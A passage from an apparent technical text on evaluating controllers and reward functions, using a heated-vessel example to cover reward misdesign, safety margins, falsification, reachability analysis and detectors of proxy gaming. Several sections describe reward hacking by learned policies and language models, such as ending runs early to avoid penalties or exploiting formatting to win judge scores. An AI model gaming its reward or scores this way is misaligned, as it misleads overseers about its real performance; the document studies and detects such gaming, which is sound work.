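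One language-model system for H-infinity design produced a controller with an overshoot of 58.3 per cent against a target of 10 per cent. H-infinity design minimises the largest factor by which the loop amplifies signals of any frequency, much as a limit on Ms caps the amplification of disturbances. A design can keep that factor low and still overshoot badly after a step, because the factor doesn't directly determine the overshoot. On the vessel's 20 °C step, the target would allow a peak of 122 °C, which is the shutdown threshold, and an overshoot of 58.3 per cent would take the temperature to 131.7 °C.

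A missed target isn't evidence of gaming. The overshoot target was a stated requirement, and checking the design against it exposed the failure. To establish gaming, an evaluator would have to show that the system improved its score by making overshoot worse, and that the resulting controller was worse than a reasonable reference design.

Language models have gamed scores in other settings. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to write answers that a small reward model would rate highly, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. Without regularisation, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the chi-squared penalty, it rose to 16.94. None of the reward-hacking experiments above used a language model to design a controller, so none documents a language model gaming a control score.

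## Measuring what the score leaves out

Engineers can find some flaws in a score before using it to train or tune a controller. They can find others only by measuring what the score leaves out, either in simulation or on the running plant.

### Checks on paper

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Some checks need only a careful reading of the formula to find outcomes that people care about but the reward omits, outcomes that it counts twice, and rewarded habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, that only tend to go with good driving. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded such habits. The vessel's ISE fails the check for omitted outcomes because it doesn't include trips.

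Another check is whether a reward gives a higher total to an outcome that almost everyone would prefer, such as a car staying parked rather than crashing halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could work out both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. One was the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, which gives a point for every metre of progress and, as they describe it, deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets about 500 points and a parked car gets none. The only substantial penalty for crashing is that the run ends, so the car misses the other 500 points.

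A reward can pass this check and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure the tolerance, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. Let p be the probability that a risky choice succeeds. The reward is indifferent between the risk and a safe default when

G(safe) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(failure)

where G is the total reward for each outcome. In their example, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, so p is 0.25. Under this reward, a car that crashes on almost three drives out of four still scores better than one that never leaves.

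The most cautious of the nine rewards was for driving through crowds. It deducts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every acceleration, and 1,000·(v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. A successful 40-metre drive totals about −31, waiting until the two-minute time limit −120, and a crash halfway at average speed about −2,340. The indifference point is then 0.96, or roughly one crash per kilometre. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term and would lower the indifference point.) Waiting scores 89 points less than arriving, which is enough to justify one crash in every 26 drives despite the large collision penalty.

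By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score better than one that gave up progress to avoid the risk. These comparisons use each reward's indifference point, the crash rate at which making progress and giving it up score equally. The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car would crash, because crashes still lower the car's reward and it will learn to avoid those that are easy to avoid.

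The same calculation works for the vessel. Suppose a designer adds 1,000 points to the ISE for every shutdown. The controller with a damping ratio of 0.5 trips on every 20 °C step, so it now scores 1,400 against 423 for the one with 0.7, and the penalty seems large enough. But suppose some other aggressive tuning also saves 23 units per set-point change and trips the heater only occasionally, when the feed is unusually hot. It has the better average score as long as

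1,000 · q < 23

where q is the share of changes that end in a shutdown. The optimiser therefore accepts a shutdown in up to 2.3 per cent of changes. With 500 changes a year, that is 11 or 12 shutdowns, far more than HSE's "low demand" limit of one a year. To lower the tolerance to one a year, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 11,500.

Designers often set penalties without such a calculation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes many driving rewards with a fixed, hand-set collision penalty, though some scale it with the car's speed or the damage. One argument for a low penalty is that a car crashes so often early in training that a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but recommend starting with a low weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the final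 policy is optimised for the right reward.

Training difficulties influence these choices. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal between pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the run, a policy without the paper's added safety term ended up colliding every time. The final design lets the arm pass through the pillars for a penalty of 0.2 points a step. Every step also carries a small time penalty, so a short cut through a pillar can score better than a long detour. Calculating when the two routes score equally would show how long the detour has to be.

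Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn comparisons of outcomes into a measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences. The person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the designer counts the pairs on which the reward agrees (P), the pairs on which it disagrees (Q), and the pairs that only the reward (X) or only the person (Y) ranks as equal. The coefficient is

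(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

which is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Take the vessel's four controllers with damping ratios of 0.357, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. An engineer would put 0.7 first and 1.0 second, and rank the other two equal last because both lose the batch. Plain ISE gets a coefficient of −0.4. Adding 1,000 points for a shutdown raises it to 0.91.

That high value is misleading, because the penalised score still allows a shutdown in 2.3 per cent of changes. No pair tests this, because none of the four controllers trips only occasionally, though the method allows pairs that include such a controller. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing ranks a car that crashes on one drive in ten above a parked one. In their study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, seeing the coefficient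 raised the success rate in choosing rewards that led to good policies by 41 per cent.

### Measurements to report with the score

Once a controller exists, an evaluator can measure what its score omits. The table shows these measurements for three gains of the vessel's PI controller during the step to 120 °C, with the trip disconnected so that the whole response is visible.

| | g = 0.51 | g = 0.7 | g = 1 |
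|---|---|---|---|
| ISE (°C²·min) | 592 | 486 | 400 |
| Least distance to 122 °C | 1.08 °C | 0.08 °C | −1.26 °C |
| Time above 121 °C | 0 | 2.6 min | 2.7 min |
| Time above 122 °C | 0 | 0 | 1.9 min |
| First jump in heater power (relative) | 0.51 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ms | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.47 |

The number of violations doesn't distinguish the first two controllers, although the second comes within a tenth of a degree of the trip and spends almost as long above 121 °C as the one that crosses the limit. Time spent in a band next to a limit is therefore worth reporting, provided the evaluator sets the band's width before seeing the results. The size and duration of a violation matter too, because a brief excursion of 1 °C and an hour at 10 °C over the limit both count as one violation. Heater power and Ms give some idea of equipment wear and fragility.

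An evaluator should report the violation rate both per step and per run, because a rate per step, like an average cost budget, doesn't show how violations are spread over runs. Bloor and colleagues also recommend reporting how much total reward varies between runs, because a policy with a slightly lower but steadier reward may be better for a plant.

They also measure how far each policy's reward falls short of the reward earned by a predictive controller with a perfect model. If this controller obeys the safety limits, it should be close to the best possible within them, so a policy that tracks noticeably better is most likely breaking them. A small lead may only mean that the controller isn't quite optimal, since it plans a limited number of steps ahead.

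Safety measures can also mislead when used alone, because a controller can avoid every trip by never heating the vessel. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, therefore count a run as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its safety cost exceeds a budget. They ran each of 12 trained policies 10,000 times on simulated robots. The table gives five of the results.

| Robot and training method | Task failures | Safety failures | Either |
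|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Car, PPO with Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Car, TRPO with Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ant, TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is a learning algorithm related to PPO. Someone who looked only at task completion would have chosen the first car, which exceeded its safety budget in 19.5 per cent of runs. When GS and colleagues added noise to that car's sensors, this figure fell to 14.6 per cent, but only because the car now failed its task in 70 per cent of runs.

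The budget in these tests was a total cost of 100 per run, so "0%" means no run exceeded 100, though individual steps may still have been unsafe. GS and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the figures describe those 12 policies and not the training methods in general.

### Turning a requirement into a signed margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements that cover a whole run, such as "never above 122 °C". *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes it as widely adopted for the safety requirements of control systems. Besides a yes or no, it gives each run a number called robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. (This robustness is a property of one recorded run, whereas Ms describes the loop's tolerance of model error.)

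As Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, the calculation starts from a margin at each moment, here 122 minus the temperature, and combines the margins by simple rules:

- "always" takes the smallest margin in the time interval
- "eventually" takes the largest
- "and" takes the smaller of two results
- "not" reverses the sign

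Suppose the vessel's temperature reads 118, 121.2, 121.7 and 120.4 °C in the first six minutes. The margins below 122 °C are 4, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.6 °C, so the robustness of "always below 122 °C" is the smallest of these, 0.3 °C. If the third reading had been 122.4 °C, the robustness would be −0.4 °C. An engineer can also require the vessel to reach 119 °C at some point in those six minutes. The highest reading is 2.7 °C above that, so the robustness of both requirements together is still 0.3 °C. A slow controller whose highest reading was 118.5 °C would have a robustness of 3.5 °C on the first requirement but −0.5 °C on the second, and so −0.5 °C overall.

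The "always" rule keeps only the worst moment, so a run that reaches 121.7 °C for a second gets the same value as one that stays there for an hour. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a version based on averages. Units also matter when a requirement combines different quantities. With margins of 0.3 °C and 20 kilopascals, the "and" rule uses the temperature margin because 0.3 is the smaller number, so engineers need to scale each margin first, for instance by its usual variation.

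The result also depends on how often the temperature is recorded. With g = 1, the temperature is above 122 °C from about 2.8 to 4.7 minutes after the step. A logger that takes a reading every 2.4 minutes would miss this. Its highest reading would be 121.85 °C, which gives a robustness of 0.15 °C when the true value is −1.26 °C.

### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect record leaves room for a substantial violation rate. If each run has a probability p of crossing a limit and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

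p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 50 clean runs the bound is 5.8 per cent, and after 20 it is 13.9 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates the same figures for robot trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for more than 30 cases.

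To show that the vessel trips in fewer than one in 500 set-point changes, an engineer would need about 1,500 changes without a trip. That is easy in simulation but takes three years on a plant that makes 500 changes a year. Counting time steps instead of runs doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring steps are far from independent. Fifty runs of 60 steps therefore don't support a bound of 0.1 per cent, even though they contain 3,000 steps. Whole runs can also be dependent on one another. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, and batches in the vessel may share a delivery of feed or a drifting sensor.

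One violation raises the upper bound further. Bloor and colleagues' reactor policy with a temperature penalty broke its limits in one run out of 50. That is an observed rate of 2 per cent, but the exact upper bound, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, is 9.1 per cent. GS and colleagues use the same method and accept a policy only if its upper bound is no higher than 5 per cent. They rejected the car policy trained by TRPO with a Lagrangian because its upper bound was 5.1 per cent, although it failed in only 4.6 per cent of runs. These bounds cover only the conditions in the test, so an evaluator who wants to find failures elsewhere has to change the conditions deliberately.

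### Why the distribution of margins is more informative

Suppose two controllers each complete 50 set-point changes without a trip, so both have a violation count of zero. The smallest margin to the limit during a change averages 1.5 °C under controller A and 0.6 °C under controller B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C for both. If the margins follow a normal distribution, B will trip in 2.3 per cent of changes on average, and it had only about a one in three chance of completing all 50 without a trip.

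| Share of runs that exceed | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 121 °C | 4.8% | 91% |
| 121.5 °C | 0.04% | 37% |
| 122 °C | 0.00003% | 2.3% |

Fifty runs are far too few to measure the last row directly, but enough to see the difference in the first. Counting at several thresholds also shows how the failure rate would change if the limit moved or a sensor read slightly low. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) likewise plots the failure rate of simulated controllers against the width of the band the system must stay within.

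The figures for 122 °C depend on the assumed distribution. Fifty margins are enough for a fair estimate of the mean and standard deviation, but not to confirm that the distribution is still normal five standard deviations out. They also give no information about rare events of a different kind, such as a valve that sticks once a year. An engineer can use the margins to reject controller B, but would need other evidence to show that controller A is as safe as it appears in the table.

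### Indicators for running plants

A running plant produces far more data than any test, and engineers commonly use it to rate each control loop. A well-known rating is the Harris index, which the chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed in 1989. It compares the variance of the controlled quantity with the lowest variance that any feedback controller could achieve:

Harris index = lowest achievable variance / actual variance

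An index of 1 means that no controller could reduce the variance further. (Some engineers subtract the ratio from 1, so that 0 is best.) The lowest achievable variance, like the lowest possible ISE, depends on the process's delay. If engineers know the delay, they can estimate this variance from ordinary operating records, without experimenting on the plant.

The disturbances in the vessel's back-off calculation, 0.3 °C every minute with 80 per cent remaining a minute later, give an actual variance of 0.25. If the heater takes two minutes to have any effect, the controller can't reduce a disturbance during its first two minutes, so the lowest achievable variance is 0.3²·(1 + 0.8²), or 0.148. The Harris index is 0.148/0.25 = 0.59, which suggests that better tuning could reduce the variation.

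The formula contains neither the set point nor the limit. If the operators raised the set point from 120.5 to 121.5 °C, the index would still be 0.59, but the share of time above 122 °C would rise from 0.13 per cent to 16 per cent. The index also leaves out heater movements and stability margin. A controller that achieves the lowest possible variance often needs large, abrupt control actions and tolerates little model error. Engineers therefore use the index to find loops that perform badly, and a value of 1 is rarely a sensible target.

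The process industries have separate indicators for safety limits. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) sorts safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of hazardous material and similar events. Tier 3 covers events that challenged the plant's protection but did not reach Tier 1 or 2, and Tier 4 covers how well the plant carries out its safety procedures. The institute intends the first two tiers for public reporting and the other two for use within a plant.

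Two of the Tier 3 indicators apply directly to control loops. One counts excursions beyond safe operating limits, and the other counts demands on safety systems, which are occasions when a relief valve, trip or similar device had to act. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, counts a valid signal to a mechanical shutdown system as a demand whether or not the device responds. It excludes shutdowns that only protect equipment and have no connection to a possible release, so the vessel's trip would belong in Tier 3 only if overheating could let the contents escape. A plant can still keep its own record of these excluded shutdowns.

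Suppose engineers retune the vessel's controller. Over the next year, its mean squared error falls by 30 per cent, while demands on the trip rise from one to six. The extra demands barely affect the tracking score. With a mean squared error of 0.25, the vessel accumulates about 131,000 units of ISE a year, and a two-minute excursion to 122 °C adds about 8. Six such excursions make up less than 0.04 per cent of the total. If the engineers remove shutdowns from the record before calculating the score, they exclude part of even that small contribution.

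The effect on safety is much larger. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, the vessel would now overheat unprotected about once every 17 years instead of once a century. The better score and the extra demands may have the same cause. For example, a higher gain may reduce everyday variation but overshoot after large disturbances, or someone may have moved the set point closer to the limit because the variation had fallen. Better tracking is therefore no reason to dismiss the rise in demands.

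A rise in demands can also be due to chance. If the true rate is one demand a year, three or more will occur in about 8 per cent of years, but six or more in only 0.06 per cent. CCPS treats a growing number of near misses as a warning of more serious events, except when a plant first introduces a reporting programme. Reports often increase then because people start to record what they used to ignore. This affects automatic trip logs less than reports that depend on staff.

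A fall in demands doesn't always mean the process is safer. If operators bypass a trip, it can't act, so the count drops while the danger grows. Engineers who compare demands before and after retuning therefore also need to check that the trip was in service the whole time. CCPS counts the discovery of a disabled safety system, or of a process upset during a bypass, as a near miss in itself.

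## Stress tests and automatic detectors of proxy gaming

Margins, violation rates and plant records describe a controller only in conditions that someone tested or recorded. An optimised controller tends to look good in the test used to optimise it, so evaluators also need tests that the optimiser never used. For learned policies, researchers have built automatic detectors for signs of proxy gaming.

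### Disturbances that the score never included

Åström and Hägglund's *PID Design* gives a simple example. Haalman's method, a set of tuning formulas, gives the whole loop a shape that depends only on the delay of the process. Its one constant, 2/3, comes from minimising the mean squared error after a set-point change. To produce this shape, the method cancels the lag of the process by setting the controller's integral time equal to it. For a process with a lag of 10 minutes and a delay of 1 minute, the formulas give a gain of 6.67 and an integral time of 10 minutes. The response to a set-point change is excellent, but recovery from a load disturbance, such as a change in the feed, is very poor.

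The poor recovery follows from the cancellation. Let y be the deviation from the set point and T the lag of the process. Without control, the deviation would die away at the rate dy/dt = −y/T. A PI controller with its integral time equal to T changes its output u at the rate

du/dt = −K · ( dy/dt + y/T )

which is zero for exactly this deviation. The proportional term withdraws its correction as fast as the integral term adds to its own, so the controller's output stays constant. With a 10-minute lag, the deviation takes 23 minutes to shrink by nine tenths.

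A set-point change doesn't produce this kind of deviation, so the test used to obtain the constant doesn't reveal the weakness. With a lag of 1 minute instead of 10, Haalman's formulas would give exactly the same set-point response and ISE, but the recovery from a load disturbance would be good.

Åström and Hägglund improve the recovery by reducing the integral time from 10 minutes to 3. For a load of one unit, this lowers the total error from 1.5 to 0.45. It also lowers the phase margin from 52 to about 32 degrees, so an engineer who adds a load disturbance to the score still has to check the stability margin separately.

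Learned policies can have a similar problem with disturbances larger than those in training. Bloor and colleagues trained two policies to hold PC-Gym's stirred tank reactor at 340 kelvin. They trained one with DDPG and the other with SAC (soft actor-critic), which encourages exploration by rewarding some randomness in the actions. In the middle third of each run, the feed temperature jumped from 350 kelvin to a random value between 330 and 370. The table gives each policy's optimality gap, its shortfall in reward against a predictive controller with a perfect model.

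| Feed temperature in the test | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random values from the training range (average) | 76.58 | 138.97 |
| 375 kelvin | 525.08 | 408.3 |

Within the training range, SAC's forceful corrections worked better than DDPG's cautious ones. At 375 kelvin they were too forceful and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. Some of the increase in the gap is due to the size of the disturbance, because squared error grows with the square of the step. The square of a 25-kelvin step is 4.7 times the average squared step in the training range. DDPG's gap grew by a factor of 2.9 and SAC's by 6.9.

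Someone who selected a policy by its results on the training disturbances would have chosen SAC. But Bloor and colleagues trained each policy only once and tried only one value outside the range, so the experiment doesn't show the temperature at which the ranking changes. It may change below 370 kelvin, since an average over ten values can hide a bad result at the edge of the range.

### Searching for the worst case

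Falsification replaces hand-picked tests with a search for a run that breaks a stated requirement. It usually works as follows:

- Write the requirement as a signed margin, for instance in signal temporal logic.
- Choose what may vary, such as disturbances, starting conditions and process parameters, and set bounds on each.
- Simulate one combination and calculate its smallest margin.
- Use the results so far to choose a combination that is likely to have a smaller margin, and repeat.
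- Stop at the first violation or when the simulation budget runs out, and report the worst case found.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains the method with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each candidate input sets the throttle at seven points over 50 seconds and the brake at three, with smooth curves between the points. When one candidate holds full throttle for the first three points and then releases it, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.42. Full throttle at all seven points takes the car to 120.2, a margin of −0.21, so this run is a counterexample.

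A search can find a failure in the vessel that separate tests miss. In the same idealised loop as before, the set-point response of the PI controller with the lower gain (g = 0.51) peaks at 120.9 °C. In this example, hot feed may also arrive at any time in the hour after the set-point change, and it would warm the liquid by up to 10 °C if the controller did nothing.

| Test | Peak temperature | Margin to 122 °C |
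|---|---|---|
| Set-point change alone | 120.9 °C | 1.1 °C |
| Hottest feed, after the vessel has settled | 121.6 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Hottest feed, 2.9 minutes after the set-point change | 122.6 °C | −0.6 °C |

The set-point response peaks after 6.2 minutes, and the effect of the feed peaks 3.3 minutes after it arrives, so the two peaks coincide if the feed arrives at 2.9 minutes. With this timing, feed that would warm the liquid by only 6.6 °C is enough to trip the heater.

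A search can still miss this combination. When the feed arrives more than about seven minutes after the change, the margin hardly depends on the arrival time, so small changes don't reveal which direction to search. Falsification tools therefore need several starting points or another way to explore widely. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues add that the margin generally has kinks and several local minima, because it combines minimums and maximums over time. Most tools use search methods that don't need the margin's slope.

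### Random sampling and reachability analysis

The simplest alternative is to draw the combinations at random. On the vessel, if the arrival time and strength of the feed are both uniformly random, about one test in 40 trips the heater. Fifty random tests would miss the problem nearly a third of the time. The odds become much worse as the number of inputs grows. If a violation required five inputs to lie in the most extreme 5 per cent of their ranges, about one random test in three million would find it.

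Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare several methods on 21 requirements from a 2025 competition for falsification tools. For every requirement, the best competition tool found a violation in all ten runs, while random sampling never found one for six of the requirements. On one requirement where violations were common, however, random sampling needed slightly fewer simulations than the best tool.

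Four of the 21 requirements concern systems with neural network controllers. The table shows how many of ten runs found a violation, with the average number of simulations in the successful runs in brackets. The last column gives results for Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own method, in which a language model chooses each test.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Best competition tool | Language model |
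|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, NN | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Neural controller, NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Neural controller, NNx | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

FReaK was the best tool in all four cases. It fits a simple model to the simulated runs and calculates where that model's margin is smallest. The language model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier tests. The language model matched or beat every competition tool on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them its first test was a counterexample in every run. A name such as "throttle" makes it easy to guess how to get a car to go too fast, but names seem to have helped less with most of the neural controllers. The language model was also limited to 100 simulations per run, while the competition allowed 1,500.

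The steam condenser shows why a failed search is weak evidence of safety. The language model found no violation in ten runs, but FReaK found one after 45 simulations on average. Random sampling also found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. By the 3/N rule, 15,000 clean tests would imply that violations make up at most about 0.02 per cent of random inputs. This is consistent with FReaK's result, because sampling estimates how common violations are under a chosen distribution, while falsification looks for a single example. An engineer who receives a counterexample still has to judge whether its conditions could occur on the plant.

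Simulation time limits the search for failures. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) aims to find a failure in as few simulations as possible, and tests its method on a simulated car with a neural controller. Some tools save time by searching a simplified copy of the system. A failure found in the copy may be caused by an error in the copy, so an engineer needs to repeat it on the full simulator or the real equipment.

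Reachability analysis can prove that no violation exists. It calculates a set that contains every state the process can reach from the allowed starting conditions and disturbances, and checks whether this set crosses the limit. For the vessel's linear loop, a simple version needs only addition. The temperature can't exceed the set-point peak plus the largest rise the feed can cause. If the feed could warm the liquid by at most 6 °C without control, the controller would hold that rise to 1.0 °C, so the temperature would stay below 121.9 °C. This bound holds for every arrival time, which no number of simulations could establish.

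The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, so the method can raise false alarms. For example, adding the two peaks for the hottest feed gives 122.6 °C. If that feed always arrived after the vessel had settled, the true peak would be only 121.6 °C, but the method would still give 122.6 °C. *RampoNN* (2025) measures this excess for neural networks by comparing the volume of the calculated set with the volume that millions of random samples cover.

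A proof also applies only to the model and range of disturbances used in the calculation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that the complexity of real systems and the informal way engineers build them limit formal methods. They also note that for many practical systems, no algorithm can settle the question in every case. Falsification can use any working simulator, but it can't certify that a controller is safe.

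### Detectors that compare rewards or policies

A counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but not whether its score came from gaming. Automatic detectors try to answer that second question from the records of training or operation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combine six of them:

- The specification gaming detector compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its value in normal episodes.
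- The proxy optimisation detector tracks the correlation between the two rewards over 50 time steps, and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below the expected value.
- The reward tampering detector looks for unusual statistics in the reward signal, such as sudden jumps.
- The objective misalignment detector looks for sequences of three actions that are rare in normal behaviour.
- The exploitation detector looks for scores far outside the usual range.
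- The wireheading detector checks whether anything has altered the program that calculates the reward.

Only the first two detectors need the true reward, and they contribute most to overall performance. Shihab and colleagues measure performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of gaming episodes caught. Removing either detector lowers F1 from 0.80 to 0.76, whereas removing any one of the other four leaves it at about 0.79 or higher. The detectors that work without the true reward therefore can't easily replace these two.

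This limits where the method is useful. A designer who could calculate the true reward at every step could often train on it directly. The detectors are more useful when the true reward is impractical to obtain throughout training but can be obtained for occasional checks, for example because experts have to review each run. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the framework requires a well-defined true objective, which may not exist where people disagree about the goal.

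Correlation also fails to detect a constant loss, because adding a constant to either quantity doesn't change it. Suppose a policy damages the product by the same amount at every step. The true reward is lower throughout, but it still rises and falls with the tracking score, so the correlation stays perfect.

Another approach compares policies with a trusted one instead of using the true reward. In 2022, Pan and colleagues treated detecting proxy gaming as an anomaly detection problem, in which a detector flags policies that behave differently from the trusted one. A more recent baseline trains a model to imitate expert demonstrations and raises an alarm if the KL divergence between the model's actions and the policy's exceeds 2. It had an F1 of 0.71 on the same test as the six detectors.

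If both policies' actions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 2 means that their averages differ by two standard deviations. Raising the vessel's average power from 40 to 41 per cent is enough to bring the liquid to 122.5 °C, but if the standard deviation is 1 per cent, the divergence is only 0.5 and the detector would not flag the change. It could, however, flag a much better controller just because that controller acts differently.

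### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, ask whether a high score survives small changes that shouldn't matter. If a simulated robot walks well only at one exact value of friction, its policy may be exploiting an error in the simulator. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes two kinds of change. One alters features that a policy might exploit, such as physics parameters, boundary conditions or sensor noise. The other alters features that matter for the task. With Δx for the average loss of score after changes of the first kind and Δc for the average loss after changes of the second, the statistic is

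G = Δx / (Δx + Δc + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on exploitable features, and the test raises an alarm if G exceeds a threshold. For language models, Akter and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6.

They say that G always lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only if neither loss is negative. In one of their examples, a language model's answer has a Δx of 0.31 and a Δc of −0.12, which gives a G of 1.63. The test still correctly flags this answer. But if Δc were −0.35, the denominator would be negative and so would G, and the test would miss an answer that depended just as much on formatting. Anyone using the statistic needs to handle negative losses separately.

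Akter and colleagues also state a theorem that a high G guarantees a gap between the proxy and the true objective. Their proof leaves out a term that can be negative. Suppose a judge gives a well-formatted answer 8 points and a plain version of it 5, while people would give both 9. The formatting accounts for 3 points, but the judge still underrates the formatted answer, so the score isn't inflated.

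On the vessel, the test would detect some kinds of gaming and miss others. The policy that trips the heater early, because the simulated run then stops adding up error, gets a total reward of −20, compared with −240 for a full run. If the evaluator lets the simulation continue after a trip, the policy loses at least 220 points. If a slightly different set point lowers its reward by 10 points, G is 0.96, and the test raises an alarm.

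The ISE-optimal controller would pass. Making the process respond 10 per cent more or less strongly raises its ISE of 400 by only 2 units on average, while increasing the set-point change from 20 to 24 °C raises it by 176, so G is about 0.01. The controller still trips the heater at every 20 °C change because its score leaves out a safety limit, not because the score depends on a flaw in the simulator.

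Akter and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments with language models. The stress test caught 76 per cent of cases that depended on formatting, but only 12 to 18 per cent of "stable" exploits, which survive a change of format, such as confidently stated falsehoods. Tracking the correlation with human judgement caught 67 to 71 per cent of the stable cases, but this again needs a measure of the true objective.

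The test can also flag a controller when no gaming has occurred. Doyle's LQG controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 6 per cent stronger than the designer assumed, so its score would collapse under a small change in physics. The controller doesn't exploit any error in the simulator, but an engineer would still want to know how fragile it is before using it.

### The reinforcement learning figures

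Akter and colleagues report that the Evaluator Stress Test achieved 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall on 2,156 expert-labelled reinforcement learning episodes. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of gaming episodes that the detector catches. A year earlier, Shihab and colleagues had reported the same precision and recall for their six detectors, also on 2,156 labelled episodes.

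The figures match because the 2026 paper's reinforcement learning experiments, as its appendix describes them, used the same six detectors and thresholds as in 2025. The results for each category of gaming are also the same, as are the results of removing the detectors one at a time. None of the six detectors changes the physics or the sensor noise to test whether the score stays high. The figures therefore measure the older set of detectors and are not evidence that the stress test works in reinforcement learning.

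In the language model experiments, removing the stress test from a set of three detectors lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694. The improvement from including it is useful but modest, and it comes from changes to text formatting, which have no direct counterpart in a control loop.

The precision also depends on how common gaming is. Experts judged that 21.3 per cent of the labelled episodes involved gaming. Given the reported precision and recall, the detectors therefore raised false alarms in about 6 per cent of the normal episodes. The next table keeps the recall and false-alarm rate fixed and changes only the share of gaming episodes. The second row of results is for a stricter threshold and uses the midpoints of the ranges that Shihab and colleagues give for it, a precision of 85 to 90 per cent and a recall of 65 to 70 per cent.

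| Threshold | Precision if 21.3% of episodes involve gaming | Precision if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 12% |
| Stricter | 88% | 21% |

If only one episode in a hundred involved gaming, about seven out of eight alarms at the standard threshold would be false. Shihab and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on the labelled episodes, so an engineer would have to choose new ones for a plant where gaming is rarer. That requires labelled examples of gaming, and such a plant would have very few.

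### Using the detectors in process control

The 15 test environments were five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid mazes and three tasks that the researchers built to provoke gaming. None was a chemical process. The simulated robots are the closest to ordinary feedback control, and gaming was least common on them, at 16.2 per cent of episodes. But they lack the long delays, drifting sensors and automatic trips of a chemical plant.

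Checking for implausibly good scores should transfer well to control systems, because engineers can often calculate the best score that is physically possible. The heater's maximum power rules out an ISE below 242 on the vessel's 20 °C step, so a reported value of 200 would mean that the simulator, the sensor or the calculation is wrong. This check needs neither a true reward nor examples of gaming, but it would miss gaming that produces a plausible score, such as 400.

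Correlation tracking is harder to adapt. A plant has no true reward at each step, though it records trips, energy use and valve movements. Trips are too rare for a correlation over 50 time steps. An engineer could instead compare the tracking score with the smallest margin in each batch, which varies from batch to batch. If the score keeps improving after a retuning while the margin shrinks, the controller may be improving the score by reducing the margin.

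A checksum can show that nobody has altered the program that calculates the reward, but it can't detect whether a policy has cooled the temperature sensor. The Evaluator Stress Test could help here if the evaluator moved the sensor or blocked the cold feed pipe next to it and then compared the scores. Nobody has reported how often such a test would succeed on a process, or how many sound controllers it would wrongly flag.

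### When a test becomes a new proxy

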